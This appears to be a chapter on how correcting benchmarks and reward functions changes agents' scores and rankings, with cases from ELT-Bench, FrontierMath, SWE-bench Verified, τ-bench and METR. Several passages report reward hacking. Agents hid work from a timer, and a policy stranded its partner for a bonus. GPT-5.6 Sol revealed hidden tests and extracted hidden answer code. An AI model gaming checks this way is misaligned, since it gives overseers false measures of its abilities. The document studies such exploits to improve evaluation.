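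Even with a solver agent in the loop, the pass rate for ordinary attempts on Terminal-Bench fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, the fixer added a test that compared the agent's calculations with a reference, and the test rejected solutions that had legitimately changed the formula. But the 11-point fall may overstate how many legitimate solutions the fixes rejected, because some of the original passes may have been unearned. Zhong and colleagues counted these attempts as honest because they had not asked the agent to cheat.

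Some designers accept fixes that they know disadvantage honest entrants. Lin and colleagues ban a technique for running several operations at once because agents had used it to hide work from the timer. They consider the ban acceptable because large programs of the kind they test usually gain little from the technique.

New rules can also run in a trial mode first. The network filter that Zarov and colleagues built can log the requests it would refuse without refusing them, so its designers can see whether it would interfere with legitimate work. The StoreBench designers rerun their honest scripted policies at every calibration. They also had eleven people with online retail experience run the shop with the same tools and limits as the agents. These people averaged 0.71, slightly above the best language model, so honest work can still score well under the repaired reward.

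The corresponding test on the stranding benchmark is to rerun the old cooperating policy after the repair and count how many agents get out. If requiring both agents to be present at the exit lowers that count below 1.4 per episode, the repair has made the intended task harder as well as blocking the exploit.

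## Reading a score before and after a correction

Correcting a benchmark can lower or raise a policy's score without any change in the policy's skill. Most of the corrections described so far lowered scores by removing credit that policies had not earned. Other corrections raise scores by restoring credit that a checker wrongly withheld.

### Corrections that raise scores

ELT-Bench tests whether an agent can extract data from several sources, load it into a warehouse and transform it into tables with specified columns. A table passes only if its columns match a reference. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 loaded the data correctly in 96 of 100 tasks but passed only 46 of 203 tables. That seemed oddly low, so *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) examined the 660 columns the checker had marked wrong and attributed 218 of the errors to the benchmark. In one case, the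 task did not specify a format for the growth rate of Aruba's economy, and the agent gave 0.0441 where the reference had 4.41, the same rate in percent.

The researchers changed the checker to accept equivalent formats. They also removed 30 columns whose reference values nobody could derive from the data. They could not correct those values because three engineers who wrote their own queries for the columns agreed with one another only 58% of the time on average. The researchers kept 32 columns with ambiguous descriptions because they think agents should be able to handle unclear instructions.

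| Version of the benchmark | SWE-Agent | ReAct agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46 tables (22.66%) | 41 tables (20.20%) |
| New checker only | 61 (30.05%) | – |
| Faulty columns removed only | 50 (24.63%) | – |
| Both changes | 66 (32.51%) | 66 (32.51%) |

(SWE-Agent and ReAct are two ways of letting a language model take actions. Both used the same model here.)

The audit could hardly have lowered the score, because it covered only columns that the checker had rejected, and false credit occurs in accepted ones. The researchers did have people check 15 accepted columns, and they found no errors. This is reassuring, but the sample is small.

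FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had a larger correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The second version came out in June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems as corrected and 12 as removed, together 42% of the original 350. Scores rose across the board and model rankings stayed similar, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

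Epoch AI originally estimated that only 7% of the problems were faulty. Its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* calculated that the models of the time would solve at most 70% of the problems, even with many attempts. On the new version, Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of the problems in the three easier tiers. Much of that difference may come from the newer model, but the earlier limit was probably also lower because of errors in the answer key.

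A benchmark can have some errors that lower scores and others that raise them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had material flaws, mostly tests that required details the task had not mentioned. Those 82 are 16% of the benchmark, so it would be hard to score much above 84% legitimately. But OpenAI found that every leading model it tested had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Correcting both kinds of error could raise or lower a model's score.

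### Did the same runs produce both scores?

If designers only re-scored the old runs, the whole difference between the two scores comes from the change in scoring. If they re-ran or retrained the policy, some of the difference may come from chance or changed behaviour.

Epoch AI used two of these procedures on the same day. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two problems. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI regraded the old answers and gave credit to five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The other was in the problem statement, so the old answers addressed the wrong question. Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10%, and two solved it. Weaker models didn't get a second attempt, so they may have missed a point. The tier has 48 private problems, so each is worth about 2 percentage points.

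The ELT-Bench scores also appear to come from re-scoring the same runs, since Zanoli and colleagues describe a re-evaluation but report the cost of only one full run per agent. If so, the rise from 22.66% to 32.51% involved no change in the agents' behaviour.

Retraining produced the rise in Pursuit, a game in which eight agents chase 30 randomly moving targets around a grid. An agent earns 5 points for helping to surround a target and 0.01 for touching one. The program moved the agents, then the targets, and then checked for captures, so a target that the agents had just surrounded could escape before the check. The reward therefore depended partly on luck.

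Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Agent Environment Cycle Games*, removed this random part of the reward by switching the order of two lines of code. They trained agents four times with each version. Agents trained on the repaired version did better every time and received 22.03% more total reward on average. With a second learning algorithm, the gain was 16.12%.

Terry and colleagues think the cleaner reward made learning easier, which is plausible. But the repair also changed which captures counted. Targets could no longer slip away before the check, so an old policy might have earned more in the repaired game without further training. Re-running the old policies in the repaired game would have separated the two effects. If they had earned 15% more, for example, better learning would have added only about 6% on top of that (1.2203 / 1.15 ≈ 1.06).

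### Did the yardstick change as well?

Many benchmarks convert raw scores to a scale between two reference points, such as a random policy and a human player:

reported score = (policy − lower reference) / (upper reference − lower reference)

A reward exploit can also affect the reference scores, especially if the upper one comes from the best scripted policy, as in StoreBench's business measure. Suppose the stranding benchmark reported every score as a percentage of the best known policy's score. The stranding policy would have scored 17.1 / 17.1, or 100%. After the repair, the retrained policy would score 14 / 14, also 100%, so the percentage would not show the correction. An entrant that had cooperated all along would rise from 82% to 100% without changing anything. Readers need the raw scores to see either effect.

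Removing tasks also changes the score's denominator. If a model had solved 200 of FrontierMath's 350 problems and none of the 12 that Epoch AI later removed, the removal alone would raise its score from 57.1% to 59.2%.

Test conditions may change around the same time as the scoring. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) because models were increasingly running out of them. It re-ran only some recent strong models with the larger allowance. A later score can therefore differ from an earlier one because of corrected problems, a larger allowance or both.

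### Did the policy do more of the intended task?

The outcome measure is the most informative number to compare with the two scores, if the correction has not changed how the outcome is counted.

| Headline score | Outcome measure | Probable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Unchanged | The correction removed false credit |
| Falls | Rises | The policy improved, but by less than the lost false credit |
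| Falls | Falls | The repair blocks honest work, or retraining went badly |
| Rises | Unchanged | The correction restored withheld credit or changed the scale |
| Rises | Rises | The policy improved, or the task became easier |

The stranding example belongs in the second row because the retrained policy frees more agents but scores lower. Pursuit could belong in either of the last two rows. Counting the targets that agents had surrounded at the same moment in both versions would help to decide, but Terry and colleagues report only total reward.

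When the checker is the only measure of the outcome, people have to judge the work independently. Zanoli and colleagues gave three engineers 20 columns that the old checker had rejected and the new one had accepted, without telling them either verdict. By majority, the engineers judged all 20 correct, which is good evidence that the higher score reflects work the agent actually did. They also judged seven of 15 columns that both checkers had rejected to be correct, so even the new score may be a little low.

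### Did the ranking change?

People often use benchmarks to choose between systems, and for that purpose an error that affects every system equally matters less than a smaller one that favours some of them. Suppose three entrants in the stranding benchmark strand their partner with success rates of 95%, 90% and 85%, and a fourth cooperates. The stranding entrants score 17.1, 16.2 and 15.3 under the faulty reward and 9.5, 9.0 and 8.5 after re-scoring, so the order among those three stays the same. The cooperating entrant scores 14 both times and moves from last place to first.

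False credit reverses the order of two systems if the weaker one receives more of it and the difference is larger than the stronger system's true lead. This happened in a study of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle a simulated customer's requests by looking up and changing database records. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) re-scored 4,320 archived episodes in which four agents attempted 30 shop tasks under varying conditions.

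The error came from how Chen's own program used the benchmark's scoring function. To work out the correct result, the function resets the database, carries out the reference solution and leaves the database in that state. The first score it returns is unaffected by this error, but Chen's program scored each episode again after the session had ended, when the database already contained the right answer. An agent that changed nothing and said goodbye could therefore pass the database check. No agent exploited this bug, but false credit distorts a ranking in the same way as it would if an agent had sought it.

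Chen corrected the scores by replaying each agent's recorded actions on a clean database. All 33,402 responses from the agents' tools matched the recordings, which suggests that the replays were faithful. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. In total, 1,244 episodes lost their pass and none gained one. (The corrected rate may still be too high, because the benchmark accepts a required number even when it appears inside a longer one.)

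| Agent | Archived success | Corrected success | Rank before | Rank after | Failures that the bug turned into passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 1 | 3 | 94% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 2 | 1 | 91% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 3 | 2 | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 4 | 4 | 70% |

The last column can be calculated from the two success rates. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for instance, failed 35.6% of its episodes, and the bug turned 33.6 of those points into passes. It received about 9.1 points more false credit than Qwen3.7-Plus but was 8.8 points behind on the corrected score, so its archived score was 0.3 points higher.

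If C is the corrected success rate and r is the share of failures that a flaw turns into passes, the inflated rate is

F = C + r(1 − C) = r + (1 − r)C

When r is the same for every agent, the order stays the same but every lead shrinks. With r at 0.9, a 10-point lead becomes a 1-point lead, which is small enough to reverse easily by chance. Here r also differed between agents, probably in part because the bug could not turn a failed episode into a pass when the agent ran out of steps or didn't give the customer required information.

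FrontierMath's rankings probably stayed similar because a wrong answer key marks correct answers wrong for every model. The errors in ELT-Bench affected agents less evenly. After the correction, the ReAct agent gained 25 tables and SWE-Agent gained 20, which erased SWE-Agent's five-table lead and left the two tied.

### Is the difference larger than the noise?

A change in rank means little if the original lead was not reliable. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's archived lead over Qwen3.7-Plus was 0.28 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.82 to 1.38. After the correction, Qwen3.7-Plus led DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by 8.80 points, with an interval from 1.98 to 15.62. Qwen3.7-Plus also led Qwen3.8-Max by 1.20 points, but with an interval that includes zero. The corrected scores therefore support placing both Qwen models above DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on these tasks, but they don't show which of the two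 is better.

The intervals are wide even though each agent attempted 1,080 episodes, because those episodes cover only 30 tasks, and repeating one task adds little information about how an agent would do on others. The effect of the correction also varied widely across tasks. The median task's score fell by 19 points, and the scores on nine tasks fell by more than 40.

When designers retrain a policy, they also have to consider how much the result varies between training runs with different random seeds. If scores have a standard deviation of s₁ over n₁ runs before the correction and s₂ over n₂ runs after it, the standard error of the difference in averages is

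√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Suppose a team trains five policies on each version of the stranding reward, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 3. The standard error of the difference in mean scores is then 1.9, so a fall of 3.1 could well be due to chance. Testing each policy for more episodes would not help much, since the variation is between policies. The team would need about 18 training runs per version to reduce the standard error to 1.

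In Pursuit, the repaired version won all four comparisons. That would still happen one time in 16 if the repair made no difference, so the direction is likely but not certain. The average of 22.03% is also not precise to two decimal places. Many benchmark papers don't let readers judge this uncertainty. A review cited in *EvalSafetyGap* found that only 16% of 445 benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

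### Is finding an exploit a capability?

Removing unearned passes from a score assumes that finding an exploit should not count as success, and this choice can change the result a great deal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports an estimate of 11.3 hours when METR counted exploits as failures. When METR counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded the range in which it considers its test reliable.

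There is a good case for giving exploits some credit. GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and once extracted hidden source code containing information about the expected answer. A security benchmark might set this kind of work as the task. A report that recorded only a failure would mislead anyone who wants to know what a model could do to a badly protected system.

A task can also allow correct solutions that its designers did not intend, and people often call such unexpected shortcuts ingenious. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the mathematician Jay Pantone reviewed AI solutions to two of his FrontierMath problems and found both valid, although they used numerical shortcuts he had not intended.

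But many exploits take no skill. Chen's scoring bug could reward an agent for doing nothing, and the Q*bert policy triggered its bug in only eight of 30 games. A score that includes exploits is therefore a poor measure even of skill at finding them. It also mixes that skill with programming ability in unknown proportions. If one agent passes 60% of tasks by programming and another passes 60% by finding the answers, their scores are equal, but only the first is much use for bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

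A fair way to separate these cases is to ask whether the method would still work without the checker and any stored answers. Pantone's shortcuts meet this criterion because they derive an answer from the problem itself, so they seem to be legitimate solutions the designer did not foresee. Extracting the expected answer from hidden code does not meet it. Some cases remain hard to classify, such as an agent that adapts a published program for a similar problem, and designers need a rule for these before testing begins.

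Finding an exploit can be a capability, but it is usually not the one named in the benchmark's title, so it should be reported as a separate result. Environments with planted exploits, such as those in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, can measure it more directly.

If exploits count as failures, the score supports the claim that the agent achieved at least that result by acceptable means while shortcuts were available. A score that counts exploits as passes shows how often this checker passed the agent's work, given what the agent could access. Any stronger claim about the intended skill requires closing the exploits and running the agent again.

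### A form for reporting a correction

Designers could prevent most misreadings by publishing a few numbers together. For the stranding benchmark, the form would look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Benchmark versions | Version 1 includes the stranding bonus of 8; version 2 omits it; both award 10 per agent that gets out |
| Original score, version 1 | 17.1 |
| Same runs re-scored, version 2 | 9.5 |
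| Retrained score, version 2 | 14.0 |
| Outcome measure | 0.95 agents out per episode originally; 1.40 after retraining |
| Exploit rate | 95% of episodes originally; 0% after retraining |
| How the exploit rate was judged | Share of episodes that ended with exactly one agent out, from the simulator's records |
| Standard errors with 100 episodes | 0.4 original; 0.2 re-scored; 0.9 retrained |

Designers need to explain on the form how they judged the exploit rate, because different rules can give very different rates, as they did in the audits of Cybench. The rule used here is easy to apply, but it also counts failed rescues as exploits. The clumsier rescue policy, which accidentally leaves an agent behind 30% of the time, would have an exploit rate of 30%. For language-model agents, designers also need to report the unchanged agent's score in the repaired environment.

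A form for Pursuit would have no entries for the re-scored result or the number of captures, both of which a reader would need to judge how much of the 22% came from better learning.

### Scores from different versions

A chart of progress over time can mislead when its points don't all measure the same thing. On the original ELT-Bench, SWE-Agent passed 2 of the 203 tables with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 46 with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the corrected version, it passed 66 with Sonnet 4.5. Of the 64 tables gained between the first score and the last, 44 are due to the newer model and 20 to the correction. A chart showing only those two scores would make the whole gain look like the model's improvement.

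Comparing scores from before and after a correction requires an overlap, meaning at least one system scored on both versions. Without one, nobody can tell progress from a change in the benchmark. Epoch AI created an overlap for FrontierMath by testing older models on the new version. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* quotes Epoch AI's announcement that it had added scores for a selection of notable models. METR's time horizons need the same care. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions an expanded set of tasks (version 1.1) and the correction of a modelling error, either of which could change a model's estimate.

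Scoring just one system under both versions is often not enough, because a correction can affect systems differently. Chen's correction lowered success by 28.8 points on average, leaving DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 64.4% and Qwen3.7-Plus at 73.1%. Subtracting the average from their archived scores would instead give 69.2% and 68.9%, reversing their order. Designers therefore have to re-score or re-run each system they want to keep on the same line. If a system's recordings are gone and the model is no longer available, its old score belongs on a separate line that ends where the new version begins.
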